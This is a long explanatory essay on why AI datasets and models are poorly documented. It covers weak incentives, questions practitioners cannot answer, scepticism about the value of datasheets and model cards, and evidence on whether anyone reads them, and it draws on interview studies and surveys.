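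### Who pays and who benefits

One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Before putting in the effort, another wanted to be sure that somebody would use the documentation.

Chang and Custis heard similar accounts at a wider range of companies, and lack of incentives was among the most common problems their interviewees raised. Some engineers and developers regarded documentation as non-technical work that had no effect on their performance evaluations or promotions, and they preferred to spend the time on technical projects. One participant, who led documentation efforts at a large organisation, thought that practitioners get "very little benefit" from model cards because they already know the information.

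The interviewees also listed benefits, such as easier onboarding, fewer repeated mistakes and quicker tracing of errors. But most of these go to the team or the company, sometimes after the writer has moved on. Winecoff and Bogen found the same weak link between documentation and promotion in their review, and they add that the problem gets worse when the people who write documentation don't use it.

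Sometimes the people who write documentation also benefit from it. An engineer told Chang and Custis that looking back at earlier work had become a daily need and saved the team a lot of time. One of the four teams in Heger and colleagues' study had begun writing its own short datasheets after developing a model on a dataset whose origins nobody had recorded. That team had already had trouble with missing documentation, so it could expect to benefit from its own. One team is weak evidence, but the case fits the idea that people document more willingly when they expect to need the documentation themselves.

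Hiring technical writers doesn't entirely solve the problem, because they still need engineers to check what they write. *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), a study of how practitioners review software documentation, found that most reviewers have a different main job and no clear reason to read carefully. Writers rely on their standing with colleagues to get reviews, and the process can collapse if a well-connected writer leaves. The study covers software documentation in general, but people who write model cards need similar help from colleagues.

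### When the firm gains and the writer loses

Suppose a writer spends three hours on a datasheet. It saves the writer one hour of answering questions, and it saves ten colleagues an hour each. The two results are:

writer's net hours = hours of interruptions saved − hours of writing

firm's net hours = writer's net hours + readers × hours saved per reader

Writing this datasheet leaves the writer two hours worse off (1 − 3) and the firm eight hours better off (−2 + 10), so the writer could skip it without being lazy or short-sighted.

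The company pays for the working day either way, so the writer's loss is two hours of work that might have counted towards a promotion. The colleagues could compensate by taking on two hours of the writer's other work, and they would still save eight hours overall. But a manager would have to arrange the exchange, since some of the readers may not have joined the company yet.

If only one colleague reads the datasheet, the writer still loses two hours, but the firm now loses an hour too (−2 + 1). This understates the firm's loss, because it still credits the writer with the hour that answering ten people's questions would have taken. If one person would have asked a tenth as many questions, the writer saves only six minutes and the firm loses 1.9 hours. On that assumption, the datasheet needs at least three readers to save the firm time overall. With fewer, the firm is better off without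 it, and a bonus for writing it would encourage work that loses the firm time.

The writer knows the datasheet will take three hours but not how much time it will save. One of Heger and colleagues' participants complained that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions anyway. If people treat the datasheet the same way, the writer recovers none of the three hours.

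The calculation leaves out the effects on people outside the firm. One reader might notice a warning in the documentation and drop a plan that would have harmed thousands of people, which would matter far more than a few hours of staff time. The writer would probably get no credit for that either, since people rarely notice a harm that didn't happen.

### Clients, startups and changing rewards

At the consultancies and AI platform companies in Chang and Custis's study, the reward for documentation also depended heavily on the client. Some clients requested thorough documentation, while others explicitly told the companies not to prioritise it. A consultant who wrote a full model card for one of the latter would be spending the client's money against the client's wishes. Some consultants also felt unsure about telling clients what counts as ethical.

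Startups tend to prioritise their product over documentation. Chang and Custis interviewed the founder who called documentation a "luxury" and another participant who said their company's products were not mature enough to document thoroughly. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern across responsible AI work, which includes bias testing and explaining models' decisions as well as documentation. Practitioners at startups recognised that this work was important, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

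Companies may have begun to reward this work more since most of these interviews took place. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of 26 interviewees volunteered their time for responsible AI work outside their official jobs. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers studies up to August 2025, report that early studies rarely found any incentive to document, but they cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which documentation had become part of some practitioners' performance indicators.

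This progress is probably uneven. The indicators cover documentation for the continuous evaluation of models, and specialists now do much of this work, so an engineer who has to write a model card may not have noticed any change. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and recent studies still report this.

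Even a small reward may help. An engineer whose team made documentation a task in its project plan told Chang and Custis that finishing the task was "a reward". Another participant, at a large company that centres meetings on written documents, took more care over them because colleagues might ask follow-up questions. Neither arrangement requires a bonus or a change to the promotion rules, but each example rests on one person's account.

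### Secrets, lawsuits and known faults

Rewards may not be enough to persuade people to write documentation if they expect it to cause trouble. It could reveal a trade secret, provide evidence for a lawsuit, or show that the developer knew about a fault and released the system anyway.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from companies that sell AI to American local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and on 39 completed copies of a 23-question form, collected by October 2025 from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. Vendors worried that public records laws would let competitors see their answers. One was unwilling to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". These concerns were strongest among small firms without much legal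 support, and all the vendors interviewed came from companies with 200 people or fewer.

The completed forms partly fit this explanation. Sixteen of the 39 earned the top score for describing the product's intended use and limits, which is fairly safe to publish and helps sell the product. But 22 earned the lowest score for describing their training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Secrecy is a less convincing reason for the missing results. Of those 21 forms, 18 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. An accuracy figure would hardly help a competitor copy the product, so the vendor may have left it out because the result was poor or because there was none.

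Lawsuits are a more obvious concern for large developers. The copyright cases that Wan and colleagues point to give a company good reason to say little about its training data. The legal effect of admitting a fault is harder to predict. If a model card states that a classifier works badly for older women, and a customer's older applicants then lose out, the statement shows that the developer knew about the fault, but also that it warned the customer, which might shift some of the blame. An engineer who can't tell which would matter more in court may well leave the statement out.

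Fear of what outsiders might learn explains much less about why internal documents are brief. Twelve of Heger and colleagues' 14 participants chose datasets that their company did not distribute, so competitors were unlikely to read the answers, yet most of the answers were still brief. Secrecy also does not fit the pattern on Hugging Face, where developers fill in the training section more often than any other.

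Some practitioners think documentation protects them. A software engineer in the same study didn't want colleagues to be afraid to work with data in case one mistake put them before a disciplinary committee, and hoped datasheets would give them more confidence. Another participant said documentation was useful if it kept people out of trouble and stopped others from interrupting them. Participants also asked for more questions about information that would protect them from liability.

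The two attitudes are compatible because they concern different entries in the form. A note that the company has approved a dataset for a particular purpose protects the people who use it for that purpose. A list of the people the dataset might harm gives its writer less protection and could be awkward later. The participant who wanted to stay out of trouble similarly argued that a datasheet should record approved uses, not speculation about harm. If many writers think this way, they will tend to record licences and omit limitations. This is roughly the pattern on Hugging Face, although a licence is also much easier to fill in.

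### Weak incentives or low value

Low completion rates don't show that the incentives are at fault. In the example above, the writer has the same reason to skip the datasheet whether ten people would read it or one, but skipping it leaves the firm worse off only if there would be ten. To find out which case it is in, a company could give all its teams the same form, reward only some of them for documentation, and measure how much they write and how much time readers save.

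If the rewarded teams wrote more and their readers saved more time than the writing took, weak incentives would have been the problem. If the teams wrote more but hardly anyone used the documentation, they had been right to skip the work before. If the reward made little difference, something else was stopping them, such as questions they couldn't answer.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Deng and colleagues report no before-and-after comparison of completion rates from the two studies of performance indicators. Proposals to reward documentation are easier to find. *Recommendations for Best Practices for Data Preservation and Open Science in HEP* (2025), written for high-energy physics, proposes making thorough documentation a criterion in performance evaluations, with recognition or rewards. Physicists also tend to see documentation as work on top of their research, so the problem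 isn't unique to AI.

*What's documented in AI?* tested whether a model's owner gains from having a good card. In November 2022, the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation. They compared weekly downloads for three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group, and found a moderate increase. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, in about 40 minutes each, so the experiment can't show whether the prospect of more downloads would persuade owners to write cards themselves. It does suggest that some owners were passing up a fairly quick way to attract users, either because they didn't know about it or because they didn't much care.

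Larger studies have found that popular models have longer cards, but these cards do not necessarily include more about risk. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 Hugging Face models collected in February 2026, comparing the top 10% with the bottom 80%, first by downloads and then by likes. By both measures, the popular models had longer cards with more code examples and more links to papers and code. Good cards may attract users, but developers with more resources may also produce both better models and better cards.

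Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, counted terms related to safety and governance in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in these counts. The developer mattered more, with cards from Meta and Google containing many such terms and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models containing few. Counting terms is a crude measure, and all 500 models were popular, so a comparison with obscure models might look different. Still, if users reward documentation, they seem more likely to reward instructions for running a model than an account of what could go wrong. A developer's willingness to write about risk probably depends more on its own policies than on users.

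Companies that complete the GovAI form do have something to gain from it. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of the forms, and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they saw it as a chance to advertise. The forms therefore contain promotional claims, such as that a product will "revolutionize government operations". Asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which is useful to a buyer but does not measure errors. One vendor did believe that sharing more information leads to better opportunities with state and local governments. But the coalition's review mainly checks that the form is complete, so a candid answer gets no more credit there than a promotional one. A company that tied employees' promotions to completed model cards could expect similar results unless someone knowledgeable read the cards.

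Better incentives would also do little to help vendors that build their products on another company's model. Many told Kuehnert and colleagues that they couldn't describe the model's training data because they had no access to that information.

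## The view that the questions cannot be answered

Other writers may be unable to answer some questions, like the vendors who had no access to another company's training data. They may lack the information, know of no good way to measure it, or not understand what the question covers. If so, more time and better incentives would mostly lengthen their answers without improving them. Clearer questions, better tests, and disclosure by whoever holds the missing information would help.

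### The datasheet questions that people resisted

When Heger and colleagues had practitioners fill in a datasheet, several struggled with the questions about use and harm. One question covered anything about the dataset's contents or how it was collected that might affect future uses, such as a skew that could lead to unfair treatment. One participant called it too broad, another found it hard to think of future uses, and a third said they could not predict the future. Another question was whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. Five participants answered with some version of "no", and others listed only restrictions from policies or regulations.

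Participants also objected to questions that they could have answered. One question in the datasheet is whether anyone has analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people it describes. "No" is an acceptable answer, but the participant who wanted datasheets to record approved uses took the question as a demand to speculate. Another objected to the question about offensive or upsetting content because no tool would supply the answer, although reading a sample of the data would give a partial one. A third was reluctant to list previous uses, which are a matter of record, because the list might discourage new ideas.

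Even the question about future uses requires less foresight than it seems. Someone who knows that a speech dataset contains almost no speakers over 60 can write that down without guessing who will use the data. Participants may have missed this because they didn't see what the questions were for. They had to be prompted, some more than once, before they connected the questions with preventing harm. A policy manager at a large company likewise told Chang and Custis that teams had great difficulty seeing why a model card's questions were relevant to their work.

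Some answers also become available after release. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners increasingly recorded failures and incidents that users had reported, and built internal databases of them. A developer who can't predict misuse before release can still document it once it happens.

### Which dataset, for whom, and in how much detail

Some participants in the datasheet exercise weren't sure what they were describing. Most had chosen datasets that grow continuously. When asked about the period of collection, one said the company had been collecting the data since its founding. Four had datasets that combined two or more others, and one of these participants sometimes answered for one part and sometimes for the other. Another participant wondered whether "dataset" meant a single file or a kind of data, and answered for a whole type.

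The exercise itself partly caused this confusion. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for static datasets, and participants had no instructions for data that change. A writer could give the dataset's size on a stated date and its approximate growth rate, so a better form would probably solve much of this problem.

Participants were also unsure who would read the datasheet. Many left their team's terms and tools unexplained, and one said the team had never thought of documenting its data for outsiders to understand without asking. Participants with heavily processed datasets found it hard to imagine why anyone else would want the data, since another team would probably start from the raw data.

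Practitioners find it hard to judge how much detail to give when they have no clear reader in mind, as some of Chang and Custis's interviewees noted. One worried that too much detail would create a "wall of documentation" that nobody would read, while too little would leave the model's limitations unexplored.

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, suggest dividing each topic into at least three questions of increasing depth. They developed their template over two years with 12 teams at a large technology company. For sensitive personal attributes, the writer first ticks which ones the dataset contains, then notes whether the team collected each on purpose, then explains why the dataset includes them and how this might affect its use. The first question was the easiest to answer but not very helpful. The explanations were the hardest, because writers had to explain decisions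 that nobody had recorded, but they helped people assess risks. Dropping the difficult questions would therefore remove some of the most useful answers.

When the person filling in the documentation can't answer a question, someone else in the company often can. In Heger and colleagues' study, data scientists who used processed datasets often couldn't say how the data had been collected, while engineers closer to the source struggled with questions about labelling. Together they could probably have answered much of the form, but hardly anyone asked a colleague, and one participant wasn't sure whether finding the answers was part of their responsibility.

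### Developers of generative models

Gaps in documentation are harder to fill when the person who knows the answer works for another organisation. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models (which produce content such as text, images or speech) on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fourteen of them fine-tuned models, which means they trained an existing model further for their own purpose. Nine participants also let the researchers analyse their published documentation. Tang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty has become the defining feature of this work, and they distinguish uncertainty about what to include, how to measure it, and who should write it.

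Open-source developers traditionally prefer short, informal documentation, and several participants doubted that their users wanted anything else. One, who makes models for creative writing, said that users often skip the documentation and ask for advice on Discord, a chat service. Another had documented ethical issues at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations.

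Participants were also unsure what they could measure. One developer tested his image-and-text model on FairFace, a benchmark for age, gender and race bias, because the test was easy to run and other developers used it. He left out hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) because he rarely saw companies report results on them. Another developer considered toxicity and bias far too hard to document, comparing them to sarcasm, which differs between cultures. Tang and colleagues reply that researchers have measured both across cultures, so at least part of the obstacle is that developers don't know the methods.

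Two developers had trouble measuring what they wanted to document. The creative-writing developer knew what his model was for but could find no good benchmark for storytelling. He compared outputs from the same prompt to see whether the model had improved, and left standard benchmark results off the card because a maths score is a poor measure of how well a model writes stories. A developer at an academic lab wanted to report what kinds of hallucinations occurred and how often. His team had tested the model informally, without a systematic process, so the documentation could give only a general warning.

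Intended uses are also harder to define for a general-purpose model. One participant, who had previously built a model that detected empathy in text, could describe its purpose fairly precisely but couldn't do the same for a large language model. To identify possible misuse, he tested the model with colleagues and consulted his company's lawyers, who thought of cases he had missed.

**Who should write it.** One developer acknowledged that his model might treat men and women differently, but saw no need to report it because the training dataset was public. He assumed somebody else might be checking for bias. Another tested models thoroughly for paying customers but relied on standard benchmarks for open releases, and told users to check performance in their own applications. A third pasted the same disclaimer into every card to make clear that his team accepted no liability.

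Some of these developers gave reasons other than missing knowledge. The developer who relied on standard benchmarks believed that measuring bias or hallucinations was technically possible, but his startup had put efficiency first. The developer who compared bias to sarcasm also asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses. Both explanations fit the view that documentation is unrewarded at least as well as they fit the view that the questions cannot be answered. The storytelling and hallucination cases are more convincing evidence for the latter, although the storytelling developer could still have described his informal comparisons.

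The sample was small, limited to the United States and the European Union, and made up of people willing to discuss documentation. In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a larger survey of 50people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who reuse them. Their paper, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), also points to mixed causes, finding that time pressure and technical complexity both contributed to incomplete documentation. Only about 7% of the invited publishers responded, so the survey can't show how common either problem is.

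### A card for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a library employee fine-tunes a language model on 6,000 old email exchanges so that it can draft replies to the public. The company that made this base model published its weights and a licence but never disclosed the training data. The table covers the main entries in Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*.

| Entry | What she can do | What she might write |
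|---|---|---|
| Developer, model type, base model | Fill in | Names and links |
| Licence | Fill in after checking the base model's terms | The licence and any conditions that carry over |
| Intended use | Fill in | Drafting replies for library staff to check |
| Out-of-scope use | Fill in partly | No unsupervised replies and no legal advice |
| Fine-tuning data and settings | Fill in | The emails' dates and languages, how she removed names, and the training settings |
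| Base model's training data | Pass on | A link to the base model's card and a note that the company has not disclosed the data |
| Performance | Test for | How many drafts staff accept unchanged, using emails she kept out of training |
| Bias | Test for | Whether replies change when only the sender's name changes |
| Risks and limitations | Test for some, pass on others | How often drafts invent opening hours, plus faults the base model's developer has reported |
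| Environmental impact | Fill in for fine-tuning, pass on the rest | Her hardware and hours, and any published figure for the base model |

She can't say what the base model learned from, because its training data is undisclosed, but she can still complete more entries than one might expect by testing how her own model behaves. If its replies are less polite to people with foreign names, she can run the same test on the base model. A similar gap in politeness there would suggest that the fault came from the base model, and no gap would suggest that her emails introduced it.

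A developer who documents a fine-tuned model can't just copy the base model's limitations. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent to produce toxic content. The developer's own test results may also not apply to someone who repeats the fine-tuning. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that fine-tuning the same model again can give very different results, because the initial weights and the order of the data vary randomly. The developer's score still describes the uploaded copy, which is enough for people who download it.

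She can't find out whether the base model's training data included personal information or copyrighted books. If she used a public benchmark, she couldn't rule out that the answers were in that data, although testing on private emails largely avoids this problem. She will also find only the faults she thinks to test for. If she had a description of the training data, she might learn that it contained very little Welsh, for example, and decide to test emails in Welsh.

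The developer may also lack the expertise for some entries. Hugging Face divides the template among three roles, which one person may combine: a developer, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", who is skilled at analysing how technology and society interact. It considers the sociotechnic necessary for the entries on bias and risks. A developer working alone can run the name test, but may not know which other groups to check or what counts as a serious difference.

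Tang and colleagues propose dividing the work along the supply chain. The base model's developer would document the training data, the fine-tuner would report performance and safety in the new application, and whoever deploys the model would keep the list of suitable uses up to date. The division is sensible, but the library employee cannot make the base model's developer do its part. The problem can also extend back through several models. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, only 28% of publishers and 31% of those who reuse models traced a model's origins beyond its immediate parent.

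### Whether the obstacle is new

Tang and colleagues say that earlier studies, including those by Heger and colleagues and by Chang and Custis, treated the obstacles as organisational: practitioners generally knew what to document but lacked time, incentives, management support or clear guidelines. They found that developers of generative models, by contrast, are often unsure what anyone can know about a model or what they should report. The difference matters because an employer can provide time and training but can't supply facts that another company keeps secret.

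The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because uncertainty about content and methods didn't begin with generative AI. Heger and colleagues' participants said in 2020 that they couldn't predict future uses. Several of Chang and Custis's interviewees found questions about later use, misuse and impact particularly difficult, and one said that "we don't know what we don't know." Others couldn't decide which fairness measures to use. These people mostly worked on conventional models inside companies.

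Organisational support also reduced some of the uncertainty that Tang and colleagues describe. The developer who used FairFace worked with his organisation's ethics team, which tried to provoke offensive outputs and helped write the section on bias, risks and limitations. One card in the study describes a test of whether the model's answers varied with gender or race when it wrote résumés, dating profiles and accounts of arrests for people in photographs. Somebody with enough time and expertise could evidently measure things that other participants considered too difficult to measure.

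The range of possible uses and the distance between the people involved do seem new. An engineer in Heger and colleagues' study could have asked the team that collected the data, but a fine-tuner may have no contact at the company that built the base model and no idea who will download the result.

Badly worded questions may account for some of the remaining blanks. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, suggest that developers write little about ethics partly because the original model card template introduced it as a vague concept at the end. They compiled a more specific list of 43 requirements, such as explaining how the developer protects the privacy of people in the data. They also checked ten cards, five praised in earlier studies and five for models trending on Hugging Face. All ten described the training or evaluation, but only six assessed the risks of using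 the model. Developers may find it easier to answer a specific question about privacy than to fill an empty "ethical considerations" section, although the study didn't test this. Answering 43 such questions would also take a lot of work.

### Writing "unknown"

One reply to this view is that a writer can always answer "we don't know". Participants in Pushkarna and colleagues' research regarded known gaps as no less important than known facts when making decisions about a dataset. They also wanted to know whether a developer was withholding information or didn't have it.

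Admitting a gap can start a useful conversation. One team in that research documented a dataset for testing fairness in computer vision, with labels for the apparent age of people in photographs. The card disclosed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable, so they asked the team how it had decided when to use that label. High shares of unknowns turned out to be fairly typical for this kind of dataset.

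Templates often make it hard to recognise when a developer doesn't know the answer. Pushkarna and colleagues found that writers put "N/A" when they were unsure, which could also mean that the question doesn't apply. *Building a model card* encourages developers to complete as many sections as they can to the best of their knowledge, but Hugging Face's annotated template doesn't explain what to write when they lack the answer. A card generated from the Hugging Face template initially contains the placeholder "More Information Needed". If the placeholder is still there after publication, a reader can't tell whether the developer looked for the answer or never edited the file.

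Developers can type "unknown" over the placeholder, but someone who could have run a bias test in an hour might write the same word to avoid the work. Developers should therefore also explain why the information is missing and what they did to find it. The library employee could write: "The company has not disclosed the training data. We asked in March and received no reply. We tested only English emails." This takes a minute to write, and a Welsh-speaking library could see from it that Welsh emails still need testing. Such a note would suit people who reuse models, since Ajibode and colleagues found that they already cope with missing documentation by running their own tests and checking other sources.

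Developers may not be willing to admit what they don't know, because a frank card may look worse than one that leaves the subject out, especially if users compare models quickly. In one card from Tang and colleagues' study, the developers did admit that their limited knowledge of the base model made it difficult to trace inherited limitations. But they also reported detailed bias tests, and a developer with few results to show may find it harder to admit such gaps.

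## The dispute over whether documentation is worth having

In interviews, practitioners mostly call documentation useful, though often for somebody else. Few think that nobody needs it. Someone who did might refuse to fill in a template even if they could answer every question in ten minutes.

### Code as the better record

Practitioners who distrust separate documents tend to trust code instead. One participant told Heger and colleagues that people work out what is in a dataset by looking at the code that generates it. Another thought documenting everything important was impossible, and said that even if someone managed it, "the code still remains the source of truth".

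Code has an advantage over written descriptions, which can go out of date without anyone noticing. One participant said they would have little confidence in a datasheet written two years earlier. Winecoff and Bogen add that software can't easily fill in the reasons behind a design decision, which are often crucial for judging possible harms. If people have to update those entries by hand and don't, the entries may become less reliable than the rest of the document.

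But code records only some of what a reader might need. A script shows which rows a data scientist removed, but often not why, and it doesn't show whether people agreed to the use of their data. A member of the team that had built a model on a dataset of unrecorded origin called the data very useful, but "useless just because there was no documentation on it".

Some of this disagreement is about where to keep documentation. Several of Heger and colleagues' participants praised GitHub repositories, which hold README files and version notes as well as code. One said the best documentation for a dataset would be a link to its repository, which would show the licence and how the team collected the data. Somebody still has to write that information down, but some of it will remain accurate, such as an account of how the company obtained consent in 2019.

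Sceptics also complain that many of the questions, especially the ethical ones, are irrelevant to their work. One participant described much of the detail in a datasheet as "Good to have. Definitely not necessary to have." The sceptics are sometimes right. For example, one of the four teams worked with a table of business metrics, where a question about offensive content has little relevance.

Practitioners can also be wrong to think a question is irrelevant. Winecoff and Bogen cite evidence that practitioners often misunderstand how bias can enter their work, and so write that it isn't a concern. Developers object to technical questions as well as ethical ones. *TechOps* (2025) proposes templates for the documentation that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires. Two developers who tried the templates didn't see why they should record details such as hyperparameters. Practitioners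 probably find it hard to see the point of any question if they don't know who will use the answer.

### The fear of box-ticking

Critics outside these companies worry that a form can replace the thinking it should encourage. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of dataset documentation tools, cites Balayn and colleagues on fairness toolkits, which are software for finding and reducing bias. They argue that people who use a toolkit come to see only the problems and solutions it supports. The same could happen with a form if a team assumes that a harm missing from the questions doesn't matter.

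*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) makes a different criticism, that datasheets improve transparency but offer no systematic way to judge a dataset's quality. It adds that many authors give only superficial documentation about their annotators, the people who label the data. A complete datasheet can therefore describe a poor dataset. This is less damaging if the datasheet gives readers enough information to judge the quality themselves, but superficial answers won't provide that.

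Some practitioners share the fear of box-ticking. Most of the 48 who helped Madaio and colleagues design a fairness checklist liked the idea, but several worried that it would make fairness look like something a team could guarantee by following a procedure. One said that "highly procedural processes" lead to "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another recalled people who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was safe.

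Participants also expected teams to game any item that set a numerical target. One said companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

Checklists have failed in fields with much higher stakes. After several airline crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped items, or ran several together, when they thought other checks already covered them. Aircraft manufacturers had written many of these checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

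Madaio and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in several ways:

- The checklist sets no thresholds. It asks teams to define their own fairness criteria and to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms to different groups. They took the idea from structural engineering, where a checklist confirms that the right people have met and discussed the risks.
- Teams complete it at points where they already pause, such as before a launch.
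- A product manager or similar lead adapts it to the product. In later work on this step, Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, note that general-purpose resources can be too vague or irrelevant to use.
- Senior managers have to support it. One participant said that teams at their company used to release products despite accessibility problems, but now "definitely block shipping".

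A checklist can also help when most of the team treats it as a formality. One participant said the only way to raise a fairness concern was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel", because no stage of development included a step for doing so. Others feared that speaking up would hurt their careers. If the checklist includes a question about fairness, an employee can ask it without seeming difficult. Madaio and colleagues cite similar evidence from surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists.

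Some of the participants' suggestions could bring back the box-ticking. One proposed that a vice-president review a quarterly list rating every product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. That would get managers' attention, but it would also give them a strong reason to aim for a green rating rather than a fairer product. Madaio and colleagues had not yet piloted the checklist with teams, so their remedies are based on what practitioners expected to work and on experience in other fields.

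### Four ways documentation could help

Winecoff and Bogen's review makes the most complete case for documentation. They excluded general fairness checklists, so their evidence is largely separate from that of Madaio and colleagues. They describe four ways documentation could improve how organisations develop and control AI.

First, documentation can inform people who use a dataset or model that someone else made. A team can check whether the intended use matches its own, or whether the training data resembles the setting where it plans to use the model. It can also learn that company policy restricts a dataset before it trains a model that it won't be allowed to use.

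Documentation can also help people from different teams work together by giving readers enough background to ask better questions. Winecoff and Bogen don't expect it to replace conversation, and they cite research in which designers preferred talking to data scientists over relying on documents alone. Writing documentation can also start a discussion. For example, teams documenting a dataset considered together how to label gender.

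The third benefit is ethical reflection, by the writer, the reader or both. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study of Wikipedia communities by Shen and colleagues, which found that people made better-informed decisions about AI systems when they treated documentation as a shared exercise in weighing values. But reflection doesn't help much if the people doing it can't change anything. In an ethnographic study that Winecoff and Bogen also cite, practitioners recognised that racial identity is complicated, but their organisation still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive categories, largely because of business demands.

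Documentation can improve both development and oversight. Developers may choose more carefully if they have to justify their choices, and a record of failed attempts can save colleagues from repeating them. Auditors need documents because they can't learn from testing a model whether anyone reviewed its risks before release.

All four are plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen call them "theories of change" and acknowledge that there is little direct evidence linking documentation to better governance. Only eight of the 37 frameworks came with empirical evidence about their use. For most of the others, somebody had filled in the form as an example, which shows that it can be completed but not that it helps anyone. Winecoff and Bogen classified only seven of the works they reviewed as studies of practitioners in their normal working environment.

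The four benefits also depend on the documents being good. An inaccurate document can waste a reader's time or hide a risk, and the reader might have been more careful without it.

### What practitioners say they gain

Heger and colleagues' participants were largely positive about documentation after filling in a datasheet. They said it would preserve knowledge that is otherwise lost when somebody leaves the team, and keep colleagues from making wrong assumptions about poorly documented data. They also said it would help new team members get started, reduce interruptions, and help data scientists find existing datasets. One participant said they currently repeat work because they can't get the datasets behind earlier models.

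Most of these benefits concern saving time or avoiding trouble, but some participants also said the questions made them think. One began considering how the questions applied to other datasets. Another liked having people think about such questions "even if they don't know how to answer".

Chang and Custis's interviewees also said that documentation helps teams find gaps and biases in a model before release, keeps colleagues aware of each other's projects, and builds trust with customers. After one product manager described his team's use of model cards at a company-wide meeting, people from other teams asked for meetings to learn more. The company's leaders already supported this kind of work, which may explain some of the enthusiasm.

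Both studies probably overstate how favourably practitioners in general see documentation. Chang and Custis recruited people who already worked on documentation. Two of Heger's co-authors had helped write the original datasheets proposal, so some participants may have softened their criticism. Neither study reports how many people named each benefit.

### Useful, but not worth the time

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study called documentation useful, but many also said they would need to see a clear benefit before creating it. These views can be consistent, because a document may help someone other than its writer, and even one that helps the writer may not be worth the time.

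One participant, a software engineer, said that datasheets would be "really useful for finding a dataset that was suitable for my purpose", but when writing one, said of some of the information, "I don't need to know". Another participant thought every question was useful for some datasets, but said "it's just not mine".

Participants expected more of documentation when asked to spend their own time on it. One participant would consider using datasheets if they took less time to fill in and helped with later work. A document can easily be useful to someone without meeting both conditions.

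Participants gave their favourable opinions after they had already spent the time on the exercise, which may also have affected their answers. They might have been less positive if the researchers had asked whether they would do the same for their next dataset.

Whether an entry is worth writing can depend on how much effort it takes, not only on how useful it is. One engineer said the team would be more willing to keep a question if it were easy to answer. The expected readers also matter. The two researchers who planned to publish their dataset liked the questions about maintenance, while most participants with internal datasets considered them irrelevant.

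Staff may say documentation is useful without intending to write any, so an employer would learn more by asking whether they would spend three hours next week documenting their latest model, and who they think would read the result.

### Ratings from a 2026 survey

Ajibode and colleagues recently surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who reuse them. About 5% of the invited users responded, an even lower rate than among publishers, and not everyone answered every question. Judging by the percentages, about 40 publishers and 70 users answered the questions below. People who care little about documentation may also have been less likely to respond.

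Users and publishers rated the importance of ten kinds of information for choosing a model, on a five-point scale from "not important" to "critical". Among publishers, 47.5% rated documentation critical, as did 37.5% of users. Slightly more users, 40.3%, rated the model's size critical. When Ajibode and colleagues counted ratings across the whole scale, documentation ranked narrowly first among users, with 12.6% of all the points compared with 12.3% for model size. An equal split would have given each kind of information 10%.

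Publishers also said how often various things prevented them from documenting a model fully:

| Reason | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time pressure / deadlines" | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| "There is little demand for detailed documentation" | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| "Documentation feels unnecessary for this model" | 15% | 41% | 44% |

Few publishers regularly consider documentation unnecessary, but more than half do at least sometimes. That may be reasonable for experiments and minor variants. Publishers value documentation when choosing a model, yet only 22% said they provide complete documentation for more than 80% of the models they release. The interviews showed the same gap between wanting other people's documentation and finding time to write one's own.

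The survey also gives sceptics some support. When asked about the risks of reusing a model, 32% of users listed incomplete or unclear documentation among their top three. Yet of those who rated the difficulty of choosing a model, only 9% found it hard, while 40% found it easy. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this ease to users' own tests and other workarounds. That is plausible, but some of these users may need less documentation than their ratings of its importance suggest.

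## Whether the documents are read and change decisions

People who rate documentation as critical may still never open it, or may read it without changing what they do. A document can change a decision only if its reader learns something from it and is able to act on it. Most research on how documentation affects readers and writers has used small groups, often in settings where the document was sure to get some attention.

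### How often people open the documents

Interviews give some reason to doubt that people rely on documentation. A participant in Heger and colleagues' study said that coworkers glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting anyway, and a developer in Tang and colleagues' study said that users skip the documentation and ask on Discord. But both were describing readers of their own documentation, and writers hear from people who have questions but seldom from those who found the answer on the page. A meeting also doesn't prove that the page was useless, since someone who has skimmed it may ask better questions.

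For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 specialists in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. One said that some people read documentation straight through, while others turn to it only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many people would read a whole model card in advance on the job.

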